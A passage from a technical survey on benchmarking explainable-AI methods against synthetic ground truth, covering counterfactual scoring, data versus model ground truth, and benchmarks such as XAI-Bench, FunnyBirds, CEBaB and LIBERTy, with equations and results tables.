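An explainer that returned only changes like the first would score zero. Velázquez Dorta acknowledges that advice to people affected by a decision, which researchers call algorithmic recourse, needs a more flexible definition of success. For data whose causes are unknown, he also suggests applying the same removal of repeats to every changed answer. That version would credit the large pay rise, but would credit the new postcode equally. A score for applicants would need to give more credit to changes that affect both answers, and to account for whether a person could make them.

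In a doctoral dissertation on explainable AI, Freiesleben distinguishes explanations of a model from explanations of the phenomenon it models. A trivial counterfactual can explain the phenomenon well because it shows what makes a letter a B, whereas a change of font that fools the classifier explains only the model.

Other researchers use terms or metrics that reflect the opposite preference. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) calls a counterfactual "true" if it changes the causal feature and "false" if it changes something else, such as the opacity of a watermark. However, it values "false" counterfactuals for the same reason that Bex rewards them, as hints that the model has learned a shortcut. *LeapFactual* (2025) aims for counterfactuals whose labels agree with the ground truth, partly because adding them to the training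 data can improve the classifier. A non-causal flip would harm the classifier if added with the classifier's new label, but would be very useful if someone corrected the label first.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) discards any flip that an independently trained classifier does not reproduce, much as Väth and colleagues treat such flips as a sign of adversarial examples. Whether this also discards the flips Bex is designed to find depends on what the second classifier has learned. If it learned from the same biased letters, it probably relies on the same fonts and will reproduce the flip, so the filter keeps flips caused by the planted bias and discards only those peculiar to the first classifier. The reference classifier in Bex never relies on fonts, so comparing against it can't distinguish a bias that any network would learn from an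 accident of one training run.

Some developers would see value in trivial counterfactuals. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* describes the aim as revealing the transformations a model responds to most strongly. A classifier that works properly should respond most strongly to the character, so a trivial counterfactual would be the correct explanation. An explainer tuned for Bex would instead search for a weaker, unexpected dependence.

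Velázquez Dorta grants that trivial counterfactuals can be informative in some cases. He justifies leaving them out on the grounds that explainers find them easily, while non-trivial ones are elusive. That was true of the faces in the DiVE experiments, but his own results on letters are different:

| Explainer | Trivial, 6 fonts, level 0.5 (%) | Trivial, 6 fonts, level 0.95 (%) | Trivial, 10 fonts, level 0.5 (%) | Trivial, 10 fonts, level 0.95 (%) |
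|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed Search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DiCE | 9.4 | 6.8 | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| xGEM | 12.5 | 6.5 | 10.2 | 6.4 |
| StylEx | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| DiVE | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Growing Spheres | 4.5 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Latent-CF | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trivial counterfactuals are rare here, perhaps because only about half of all changes of character alter the true label. Discarding them therefore has little effect on the ranking. If the percentages in this table and the table of changed answers have the same base, xGEM's 70.6% in the first setting drops to about 58% without the trivial ones, still well above the oracle's 40.6%. xGEM falls so far behind the oracle because repeats are removed. Discarding trivial counterfactuals could have a much larger effect if a lender used the score for loan decisions, because a sound model should respond most to income and debt.

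## Ground truth about the data and ground truth about the model

With synthetic data, we know exactly how each example got its label. That knowledge describes the data, whereas an explanation method is supposed to describe the classifier. Scoring explanations only against the known labeling process assumes that the classifier learned the rule behind the labels, which training doesn't guarantee.

Data ground truth is the set of attributes that determine the label in the generative process. Model ground truth is the set of attributes that the trained model actually uses. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) draw this distinction in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and choose model ground truth. In their view, an explainer should describe how the model reaches its prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation.

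### Two features that are always equal

Suppose every example has two binary features, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. The experimenter sets the label to y = x₁. Training happens to produce the model f(x₁, x₂) = x₂, which is right on every example.

Take the input (1, 1) and set each feature to 0 in turn:

f(1, 1) − f(0, 1) = 1 − 1 = 0

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) = 1 − 0 = 1

The model ground truth is (0, 1) and the data ground truth is (1, 0). A faithful explainer returns (0, 1), so a benchmark that uses the data ground truth scores it as wrong on both features. An explainer that returned (1, 0) would get a perfect score even though it misdescribes the model.

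Measuring the model's accuracy doesn't help, because the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) never occur in the data. At least five different models are perfect on this dataset, and they respond differently when features drop from 1 to 0:

| Model | Fall in output, x₁ set to 0 | Fall in output, x₂ set to 0 | Fall in output, both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of x₁ and x₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
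| Smaller of x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Larger of x₁ and x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Identical features are an extreme case, but benchmark designers often add strong correlations on purpose. Each correlation gives the model an alternative to the intended rule.

### How often the two come apart

Researchers still grade explainers against ground truth about the data. Massi (2026), in *IMEX*, tests an explainer on three synthetic tables of business records. For each target, an answer key of 0s and 1s shows which features the generating rules connect to it. Massi warns that explanations become unstable when the model fits badly, and therefore reports the fit. The models explain over 99.9% of the variance in the number of purchases but only 63% of the variance in age and 56% in annual purchases. If an explainer disagrees with the key about age, the cause may be the model rather than the explainer. Even a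 model that fits well may use features other than those in the key, because the tables deliberately include correlated features that could substitute for one another.

The problem has a longer history in work on graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules by passing information along their links. Experimenters plant a small pattern of nodes and links that determines the label, then check whether the explainer highlights it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) object to this check in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*. They tested five explainers on models whose accuracy the evaluation framework *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists as 81% to 100%, and their code includes three test problems, called infection, community and saturation. *BAGEL* (2022), a graph benchmark, also cautions that it isn't always clear whether the model used the supposed ground truth in its decision.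 If a graph contains the planted pattern twice and the network needs only one copy, an explainer that highlights only the copy it used is correct about the network but is credited with finding only half of the ground truth.

However, *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022) found a strong positive correlation between two kinds of explanation score on three graph datasets with known answers. The first measured agreement with the known answers. The second tested whether the highlighted part was necessary for the trained model's prediction and whether it was sufficient on its own. Data ground truth was therefore a fair stand-in for model ground truth on these datasets, presumably because the networks had learned the planted patterns, but finding this out required testing the models.

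Data ground truth is most useful when the model fits well and the features vary freely, because few functions then fit the data. Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, used it to show that an explanation was wrong. Their networks compute new linear weights for each input, and users read these weights as the explanation. At one point of a synthetic function, the true slopes were 0.667 and 0.905. The original design gave weights of −0.005 and 0.009, which implied that neither feature mattered. A version that penalizes weights for failing to predict nearby outputs gave 0.656 and 0.913. The two networks had almost the same test error, 0.0115 and 0.0118, against 0.0100 for the true function. Both had probably learned roughly the right function, and the original design's weights described it incorrectly.

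### Putting the model into the correct answer

Liu, Khandagale and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning*, compute the correct attribution from the trained model itself. Their benchmark, XAI-Bench, consists of synthetic tables, and its most demanding score uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Let v(S) be the model's average output when the features in the set S keep their values and the others vary:

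v(S) = E[f(x′) | x′ agrees with x on S]

The Shapley value of a feature is the average amount by which adding it to S raises v, taken over every order in which the features could be added. With two features, the value of the first is

½[v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½[v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

With real data, v(S) is hard to estimate, because few records may agree with x on all of S. Liu and colleagues draw the features from distributions whose conditional distributions they know exactly. For example, if two jointly normal features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the second equals a, then the first is normal with mean ρa and variance 1 − ρ². An explainer's score is the correlation between its weights and the true Shapley values. The number of sets S doubles with each added feature, so the score is practical only for tables with few features.

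Even an experimenter who knows the distribution exactly must choose how the missing features vary. In the earlier model f = x₂, suppose that (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally common and that we are explaining the prediction at (1, 1). If the missing feature follows its conditional distribution, x₁ = 1 implies x₂ = 1. Then v(∅) = ½ and the other three values are 1, so each feature gets ¼, and x₁ receives half the credit even though the model doesn't use it. If the experimenter instead draws the missing feature independently, v({1}) falls to ½ and the Shapley values are 0 for x₁ and ½ for x₂.

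Liu and colleagues support both versions, recommending independent draws for explaining why a model refused a loan and conditional draws for finding the causal features in a drug response. Following earlier work, they call independent draws "true to the model" and conditional draws "true to the data". But in the example neither version gives (1, 0). The joint distribution doesn't show that the experimenter copied x₁ and not x₂, so an explanation can be true to the data in this sense without matching the data ground truth.

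Their results depend heavily on the metric. They trained a neural network on nonlinear data in which every pair of features had a correlation of 0.5. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs around the input, had a correlation of 0.71 with the true Shapley values. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values on the assumption that features are independent, reached 0.81, and SHAPR, a variant for dependent features, reached 0.93. The explainer breakDown came last at −0.13, below random weights, but ranked first on monotonicity, another metric, which suits the way it selects features. Raising the correlation between features to 0.99 also lowered LIME's score by up to about 90% on a measure of whether the weights track the effect of replacing single features.

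### Building the model by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) set the weights of small networks by hand instead of training them, so that each network shows one known behaviour, and they generate data to match. In one network, the weight on a continuous feature is w⁽¹⁾ when a paired yes/no feature is 0 and w⁽²⁾ when it is 1. They derive the expected attributions by replacing features with a reference value, usually 0. The network computes the labelling rule exactly, so it can't have learned a substitute for it.

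Guidotti had earlier written classifiers as sets of rules. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that this works only for testing explainers that rely on inputs and outputs alone. A handcrafted network also has gradients, so it can be used to test gradient-based explainers too.

Two of the behaviours caused problems. In the "conflicting features" test, one feature cancels the effect of another, as when a fever drug makes a normal temperature uninformative. In the "pertinent negatives" test, a value of 0 is informative, as with a heart rate of 0. The figures are mean squared errors, so lower is better, and they include those of a trained network for comparison.

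| Explainer | Conflicting, handcrafted | Conflicting, trained | Meaningful zero, handcrafted | Meaningful zero, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input × Gradient | 0.175 | 0.108 | 11.899 | 0.953 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.345 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.000 | 0.351 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.574 | 0.000 | 0.301 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.218 |

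Input × Gradient multiplies each feature's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that feature, so a feature with value 0 always gets an attribution of 0. In the handcrafted network for conflicting features, the two features cancel each other out, which reduces the gradients inside the network to zero. Gradient-based explainers then assign both features zero attribution.

Another test exposed a software bug. Some features add the same amount to the score of every class and so can't affect the predicted probabilities. DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, should give these features no weight. The version in Captum, a popular library, had an average error of 62.9. The error fell to zero when Lee and colleagues applied DeepLIFT to the scores instead of the probabilities and added the normalisation that its inventors recommend.

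Lee and colleagues concede that results on handcrafted networks may not carry over to trained ones. They reply that only a synthetic model is certain to match the data, that real problems contain the same behaviours, and that the trained networks allow a comparison. The comparison partly supports the concern. For conflicting features, Shapley value sampling has the lowest error on the handcrafted networks, but Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT do slightly better on the trained ones. Lee and colleagues suspect that a trained network spreads the conflict over many neurons, so that fewer slopes are zero.

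In the columns for trained networks, the correct answers still come from the intended function, which the networks may not have learned exactly. The trained networks for the meaningful-zero test had an average squared prediction error of 1.1, so some of the error in the last column may come from the network rather than the explanation method.

The image tests in XAI-Units also use trained networks. An explainer scores higher when more of its attribution falls on the foreground shape rather than the textured background. When every shape was equally common on every background, the explainers put about 95% of the attribution on the shape for a convolutional network, but only 68% to 71% for a vision transformer, which compares distant patches of a picture directly. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the transformer can draw freely on any patch. If so, the explainers score lower for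 correctly describing the transformer's behaviour.

Failing on a handcrafted network is therefore stronger evidence than passing. A failure shows a fault in the explainer or its code, but a pass is only weak evidence that the explainer will work on networks that reach the same answers in another way.

### Taking birds apart

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, keep the trained network and measure what it uses. They draw cartoon birds with five parts: beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The parts come in 4, 3, 4, 9 and 6 versions, which gives 2,592 combinations, and 50 of these serve as species. The drawing program can redraw any bird without, say, its beak. The importance of the beak is then

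f(x) − f(x without the beak)

where f is the network's raw score for the species. An explainer's heatmap also yields a number for each part, for example the total attribution inside it. For each bird, Hesse and colleagues compute the rank correlation ρₙ between these numbers and the measured drops, and then average over N test birds:

score = ½ + (1/2N) Σ ρₙ

A score of 1 means that the explainer always ranks the parts correctly, and ½ means that its ranking is no better than chance.

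The designers also use data ground truth, but carefully. They know which sets of parts suffice to identify each species. One check measures how much of such a set the explainer has highlighted. It uses whichever set best matches the explainer's highlights and excludes birds that the network misclassified.

Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of network and explainer. All were weak at ranking the parts by importance, even where the explainers located the important areas well. The explainers' relative performance varied by network. BagNet, which scores small patches of the image separately and combines the scores linearly, had the best overall result. Hesse and colleagues suggest that heatmaps suit BagNet because it processes the patches more independently. If so, the score depends on both the explainer and how well a heatmap can describe the network.

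Hesse and colleagues also tested a counterfactual explainer that swaps regions between the network's internal representations of two birds until the predicted species changes. For birds seen from the same angle and differing in about four parts, an average of 2.75 swaps per pair matched different parts, such as a beak with a foot. They count such swaps as incorrect because people can't make sense of them. This is a fair test of whether people can understand an explanation, but not of whether the explanation is true of the network, since a network that changes its answer after such a swap does respond to it.

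### Silhouettes, outlines and tables

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extend the method to other kinds of data. In their notation the importance of a component Sⱼ, which can be any group of features, is

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without Sⱼ)

For binary images, they turn the birds into silhouettes. Without colour, three species become indistinguishable from others, which leaves 47 species. They remove a wing by setting its pixels to the background value. For time series, they trace the silhouette's outline and record each point's distance from the centre, which gives a series of up to 1,251 steps. To remove a wing from the series, they remove it from the image and trace the outline again.

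The tables have three features, each with a value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The label is 1 if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

Here "removing" a feature means lowering it by one step.

The three models differ greatly in quality. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, are 0.89 for silhouettes, 0.63 for time series and 0.98 for tables. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues argue that these differences don't matter, because gⱼ describes what the model does whether or not its predictions are correct. A benchmark based on data ground truth couldn't use a model with an F1 score of 0.63.

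Several measures compare each explainer's importance values eⱼ with gⱼ. Similarity is Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ), which is 1 for a perfect match when each set of values adds up to 1. Kullback–Leibler divergence is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the two distributions differ more.

| Explainer | Silhouettes: similarity | Silhouettes: divergence | Time series: similarity | Time series: divergence | Tables: similarity | Tables: divergence |
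|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.343 | 1.915 | 0.522 | 0.790 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.293 | 1.217 | 0.442 | 0.907 | 0.560 | 3.806 |
| Gradient | 0.378 | 1.903 | – | – | 0.980 | 0.092 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 1.895 | – | – | 0.636 | 2.011 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 1.551 | 0.007 | 5.315 | 0.601 | 2.315 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 1.905 | – | – | 0.642 | 1.983 |
| LORE | – | – | – | – | 0.784 | 1.204 |
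| T-SHAP, ROI | – | – | 0.386 | 1.784 | – | – |
| T-SHAP, Window | – | – | 0.424 | 1.055 | – | – |

On silhouettes, LIME has the worst similarity and the best divergence. It also has the highest score, 0.93, on a third measure, which is how well an explainer separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. KernelSHAP scored 0.85, and the other four explainers scored between 0.50 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. LIME and KernelSHAP both start by dividing the picture into regions, which separates the bird from the background, but they don't reliably identify which part of the bird matters.

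The other differences in similarity on silhouettes are too small to interpret. Integrated Gradients has a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so with 470 test images the mean has a standard error of about 0.02. Scores between 0 and 1 with that mean can have a standard deviation of at most 0.49, so many images must score close to 0 or 1, and few score near the mean.

RISE did best on time series. It hides random stretches of the series and averages the effects, which is close to how the benchmark defines importance. KernelSHAP almost completely failed, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest this is because it treats each time step as a separate feature. They also gave it a small reference dataset to save computing time. The time-series ground truth may itself be flawed, because removing a wing can change the length of the outline. That would shift all the later steps, so the change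 in the model's output may reflect more than the missing wing.

Gradient's near-perfect result on tables is weak evidence of its general merit. A change of 0.01 is so small that gⱼ is almost exactly 0.01 times the slope of f, and Gradient computes that slope. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT instead explain how the output at x differs from the output at a baseline of 0. Suppose the network's output follows the sum of sines and x = (1, 0.5, 0.5). Lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by 0.00006 and lowering x₂ reduces it by 0.0028, so x₂ looks about 45 times as important. Setting them to 0 reduces the sum by 0.5 and 0.18, which makes x₁ more important. Both results correctly describe the same model, because how much it uses a feature depends on which change the experimenter specifies.

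### Joint effects and unfamiliar inputs

Removing one part at a time can miss the joint effect of several parts. In the example with two equal features, the output of the model that returns the larger of x₁ and x₂ doesn't change when only one feature is set to 0, so its single-removal ground truth is (0, 0). The model still depends on the features, because setting both to 0 changes its output. This kind of redundancy is likely in FunnyBirds, where tails and wings alone form 54 pairs for only 50 species, so many species should be recognisable without a beak.

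Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their measure assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately. They argue that explanations have to simplify, and that testing for joint effects would be premature because most explainers give one number per feature. Two of their other checks do remove several parts at once, deleting either all the parts the explainer marks as important or all the others.

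Massi proposes measuring the joint effect directly. If Δᵢ is the absolute change in the prediction when feature i is missing, and Δᵢⱼ the absolute change when i and j are both missing, the interaction is

Iᵢⱼ = |Δᵢⱼ − (Δᵢ + Δⱼ)|

At (1, 1), the formula gives |1 − (0 + 0)| = 1 for the model that returns the larger feature, which correctly signals an interaction. But the absolute values can also make it signal an interaction where there is none. For the model x₁ − x₂, which has no interaction, removing either feature changes the output by 1 and removing both changes it by 0, so the formula gives 2. Massi presents the measure as an extension and hasn't yet validated it. Shapley values take all combinations into account but compress them into one number per feature. At (1, 1) with a baseline of 0, they are (½, ½) both for the model that returns the larger feature and for the one that returns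 the smaller, although either feature alone is enough for the first model to output 1 and the second requires both.

Removing a feature can also produce inputs that were absent from the training data. If two features are always equal, the input (1, 0) never occurs, and the model's output for it depends on incidental details of training. A ground truth based on that output describes the model correctly but may be irrelevant to any input the model will receive.

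Each way around this has a drawback. Hesse and colleagues include birds with missing parts in the training set and label them with every species that fits the remaining parts, so a beakless bird is within the training distribution. Anyone who wants to test explainers on an existing classifier this way would have to retrain it. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues' small steps keep the tables on the original grid of values but measure only slopes. The conditional draws in XAI-Bench produce only realistic combinations, but they assign importance to features that the model doesn't use.

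Liu and colleagues also include a metric that removes features from the data and trains a new model. They warn that it may be inaccurate when features are highly correlated. In the example, a model retrained without x₂ would use x₁ and still predict perfectly, so x₂ would seem unimportant even though the original model used only x₂.

### What Bex measures

Bex avoids this problem because it is based on changes in the trained classifier's output and uses the reference classifier only to sort them. In the two-feature example, the trained classifier outputs x₂ and the reference classifier outputs x₁. Setting x₂ to 0 changes only the trained classifier's output, which is a non-causal flip. Setting x₁ to 0 changes only the reference classifier's output, which is a causal flip. Both count as successes for the explainer because they show that the trained classifier uses the wrong feature. If the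 trained classifier had output x₁ instead, changing x₁ would be trivial and changing x₂ would do nothing. Every explainer would correctly score 0 because the classifier would have no fault to find.

So an explainer gets no credit for changing the font merely because the experimenter planted a correlation there. This keeps the score valid even if a Bex classifier failed to learn some of the planted fonts, but the oracle explainer is still affected, because it changes the font based on the correlation in the data ground truth. If the classifier had learned some other shortcut, the oracle would find little, and ordinary explainers would look better by comparison than they should.

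Bex also counts what an explainer finds without establishing how much there was to find. The experimenter could use the generator to work this out. For each letter, they could draw the 47 other fonts, the 47 other characters and the other background colour, one change at a time, and record which of the 95 pictures change exactly one classifier's answer. They could then report the share of these revealing changes that an explainer finds, at least for single changes to these three attributes.

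## Known generative processes for text and language models

Bex can redraw a letter in another font by changing one entry in a list of attribute values. Text is harder to control. No simple program can write a restaurant review from the facts that it should praise the food and complain about the noise, or change the praise to a complaint without altering the rest. Researchers first paid people to do the rewriting and have since used language models. A separate line of work generates the kind of numbers that a language model computes internally, instead of text.

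### Restaurant reviews rewritten by hand

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) built *CEBaB*, a dataset of 15,089 texts, from 2,299 real reviews on the booking site OpenTable. They asked crowdworkers to rewrite each review so that a single aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned while everything else stayed the same. In their toy example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five workers then labelled the aspects of each text, and five gave it a star rating.

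The explainers under test don't return a changed review. Each one estimates how much a change in one aspect would shift the output of a sentiment classifier f, which gives a probability to each of the five star ratings. The rewritten pairs supply the reference value:

effect of the change = f(x′) − f(x)

Here x is one version of a review and x′ is the version with the aspect changed. The effect is a list of five numbers, one per star rating. An explainer's error is the distance between its list and the effect, averaged over all pairs. Abraham and colleagues use three distances. Cosine distance depends only on the directions of the two lists, the difference in norm depends only on their magnitudes, and Euclidean distance depends on both.

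The reference value describes the classifier, so it is a model ground truth and can differ from the effect on human ratings. When service went from negative to positive, the workers' ratings rose by 0.98 stars on average, while those of BERT, a language model fine-tuned on the reviews, rose by 1.42. An explainer that reported 0.98 for BERT would therefore be wrong.

These are the errors for BERT with five star ratings, where lower is better:

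| Method | How it estimates the effect | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate counterfactual | Finds another real review with the desired aspects | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Predicts the classifier's output from the four aspects | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | Erases the aspect from the classifier's internal representation | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP | Compares average outputs for reviews with each value | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
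| CausaLM | Trains a second model to ignore the aspect | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| TCAV | Measures the output's slope along a direction for the aspect | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among the aspects by Shapley values | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | Subtracts two random outputs | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Abraham and colleagues meant the approximate counterfactual as a simple baseline and conclude from its success that the field needs better explainers. The comparison was uneven, though, because the baseline and S-Learner received the aspect's new value, while TCAV and ConceptSHAP did not. An explainer without information on whether the food got better or worse has little chance of predicting the direction of the effect.

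The ranking is now out of date. The classifiers were BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and an LSTM, an older type of network, and a later method soon outperformed the baseline. In 2023, Gat and colleagues used a large language model to rewrite the review and measured how the classifier's output changed, which gave the best explanations on CEBaB up to that point.

Workers checked the rewritten pairs, and for 99% of the edits a majority agreed that the aspect had reached its intended value. Abraham and colleagues also had 176 cases in which two edits started from the same review with the same goal, and in most of them the two ratings differed by at most one star. But their random sample of pairs includes "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!", which count as differing only in ambiance. Three of five workers took the first as a complaint about the ambiance, and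 three of five saw no mention of ambiance in the second. The whole change in rating, from one star to five, therefore counts as an effect of ambiance in the dataset.

### A causal model that ends in a language model

*LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the crowdworkers with equations and a language model. The equations generate the attributes of an imaginary person, and GPT-4o writes a text to match them.

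One of their three datasets consists of personal statements from job applicants. The equations represent each attribute as a whole number, such as 0 for female and 1 for male, or 0 to 3 for education from high school to doctorate. They calculate education as

education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise

rounded to the nearest whole number and kept between 0 and 3. The noise is a random draw that stands for everything else that affects a person's education. Similar equations produce work experience, certificates, socioeconomic status, volunteering and finally the applicant's quality, which is the label that the explained model has to predict.

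To make a counterfactual, Toker and colleagues change one attribute, keep every noise value, and recalculate whatever depends on the changed attribute. Suppose an applicant has race 2 and age 1, and the noise values are as shown below. (The values are invented, and they leave socioeconomic status at medium and volunteering at "no" in both versions.)

| Attribute | Equation | Noise | Male applicant | Female applicant |
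|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 0.2 | 1.8, master's | 1.4, bachelor's |
| Work experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.1 | 1.2, 6–10 years | 0.9, 6–10 years |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + work) + noise | 0.1 | 0.55, yes | 0.4, no |
| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + work) + noise | 0.4 | 1.6, recommended | 1.0, potential hire |

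Changing the gender also made the applicant lose a degree, a certificate and the top grade. The program can reuse the noise because it drew the noise itself. With real applicants, researchers would have to infer the noise because they couldn't observe it.

The equations are not meant to describe the real world accurately. For example, the equation for education treats four racial groups as equal steps on a scale, which is not sound sociology. Toker and colleagues argue that the benchmark tests whether an explainer describes the explained model, and that the model can be trained on data from invented equations for this purpose.

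GPT-4o then receives the attribute values, but not the equations. It runs at temperature zero, so it always chooses the most probable next word. This removes the randomness, but each combination of values would then produce only one, bland text. Toker and colleagues therefore add two inputs, a persona with personal details and a template for the structure of the text, both written by another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. With 990 personas and 1,235 templates for the personal statements, each combination of attributes can produce up to 1.2 million texts. The original and its counterfactual share a persona and template.

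The three datasets are as follows:

| Dataset | Text | Label | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No violence, verbal or physical | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Not recommended, potential hire or recommended | 998 | 313 |

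In disease detection the causation runs from the label to the attributes, because the disease determines the symptoms.

### How the explainers did on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues explained five models. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on the generated texts, and used Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o without further training. The reference effect is again f(x′) − f(x), and the error is the mean of CEBaB's three distances.

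They add a second measure, order-faithfulness, for explainers whose numbers have no fixed scale. It compares two changes to the same text, such as a higher degree and more work experience, and checks for each possible label whether the explainer correctly identifies which change raises the label's probability more. The score is the share of correct answers, so guessing would score about 0.5. If more experience raises the probability of "recommended" by 0.3 and a higher degree raises it by 0.2, an explainer that returns 5 for experience and 3 for the degree gets full credit for that label.

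| Explainer | Error, average | Order, average | Order, DeBERTa | Order, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| Matching, predicted attribute probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Matching, predicted attribute values | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Matching, sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Matching, general-purpose encoder | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
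| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Erasing the attribute (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.42 | – |

The matching methods look for the three most similar existing texts that have the desired value of the attribute. CEBaB's baseline was similar but used only one text. The matching methods differ in how they measure similarity. The best-performing one uses the internal representation of a DeBERTa model that Toker and colleagues fine-tuned to predict the label. When the explained model is also a fine-tuned DeBERTa, this method relies on something close to a copy of it. Its lead over the next method is 0.10 in that case and only 0.02 for GPT-4o, so the average overstates its advantage.

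Having a language model rewrite the text was the best method on CEBaB, but on LIBERTy it did no better than chance at ranking the effects. Toker and colleagues argue that the method did well on CEBaB because it imitates human editors, who also change as little as possible. In LIBERTy, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, and a language model that edits the text doesn't have the equations that determine this.

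Their own results fit this explanation poorly. In disease detection only two symptoms influence another one, so most changes have no knock-on effects, yet rewriting scored worst there, with 0.36 for order. Matching on predicted attribute values looks for texts in which every other attribute stays the same, so it ignores knock-on effects too, and it scored 0.69. Toker and colleagues also tried four prompts for the rewriting. The one that told the model to hold all other attributes fixed scored 0.58, against 0.54 for the prompt that explained their causal roles. (The text of the paper calls the second prompt the best, and the main experiments use it.)

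The source of the texts is a more likely cause, which Toker and colleagues also mention. Matching retrieves texts that GPT-4o wrote by the same process as the test texts, while Gemini produced the rewritten ones. The explained models may respond to differences in style between the two sets of texts. If so, the result is better evidence about the value of data from the right source than about rewriting as a method.

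The dataset also lets researchers check the explained models by comparing how strongly their predictions respond to an attribute with that attribute's true effect in the equations. Toker and colleagues report that GPT-4o responds weakly to demographic attributes and suspect that its developers trained it to do so. Its response to race was weak in the personal statements, at 0.42 compared with a true effect of 0.64. In the nurse interviews, however, its response to race was 0.72, the strongest of the five models and well above the true effect of 0.48. GPT-4o had also never trained on these invented worlds, which would explain a weak response even if its developers had not deliberately reduced it.

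### Is the process still known?

The process that chooses the attributes is as well known as anything in Bex, since every equation and noise value is recorded. Toker and colleagues can use GPT-4o to turn any list of attributes into text, but no one can write down the rule that determines the wording of its output.

They argue that it is enough for the experimenter to be able to run the process. At temperature zero, the text is a fixed function of the attributes, persona and template, so f(x′) − f(x) is the exact effect of the change within this process. This requires GPT-4o to always return the same text for the same prompt, and anyone who later extends the dataset will need the same version of GPT-4o. If both conditions hold, the process is known in the sense that the experimenter can compute with it.

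GPT-4o also changes details that are not in the list of attributes. One published example turns a male nurse into a female one, and the equations move the nurse from the psychiatric department to intensive care. Those changes are intended, but GPT-4o also dropped the name James, reordered the interview questions, and rewrote the nurse's career. The man had trained as a registered nurse before becoming a licensed practical nurse, while the woman had trained as a licensed practical nurse from the start. If the explained model responds to the career history, the benchmark records the response as an effect of gender.

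Changing the font in Bex can similarly make the strokes thinner. But a given letter has the same strokes whenever it appears in the same font, whereas GPT-4o may add something different to each text.

The attribute may also be missing or unclear in the text. Toker and colleagues had a sample checked by 13 people, who could find or infer 97.9% of the attribute values in the nurse interviews and 100% in the medical posts, but only 84.7% in the personal statements. An applicant has eight attributes besides the label, so the average statement leaves out or obscures more than one of them. If the changed attribute is missing, the measured effect comes from incidental rewording or from changes in downstream attributes.

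The difference in output is real, and a faithful explanation should reflect it. But calling it "the effect of gender" is accurate only if GPT-4o's unrequested changes count as part of that effect.

To measure how much this matters, the experimenter could give GPT-4o the same attributes in a different order and record how much the explained model's output changes, since no attribute could have caused that change. CEBaB's 176 double edits did something similar for human writers. The experimenter could also have a second language model write all the texts and see whether the explainers rank the same. Toker and colleagues suggest averaging over several counterfactuals as an alternative to fixing the temperature. Averaging would also dilute the incidental changes.

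### People or a language model?

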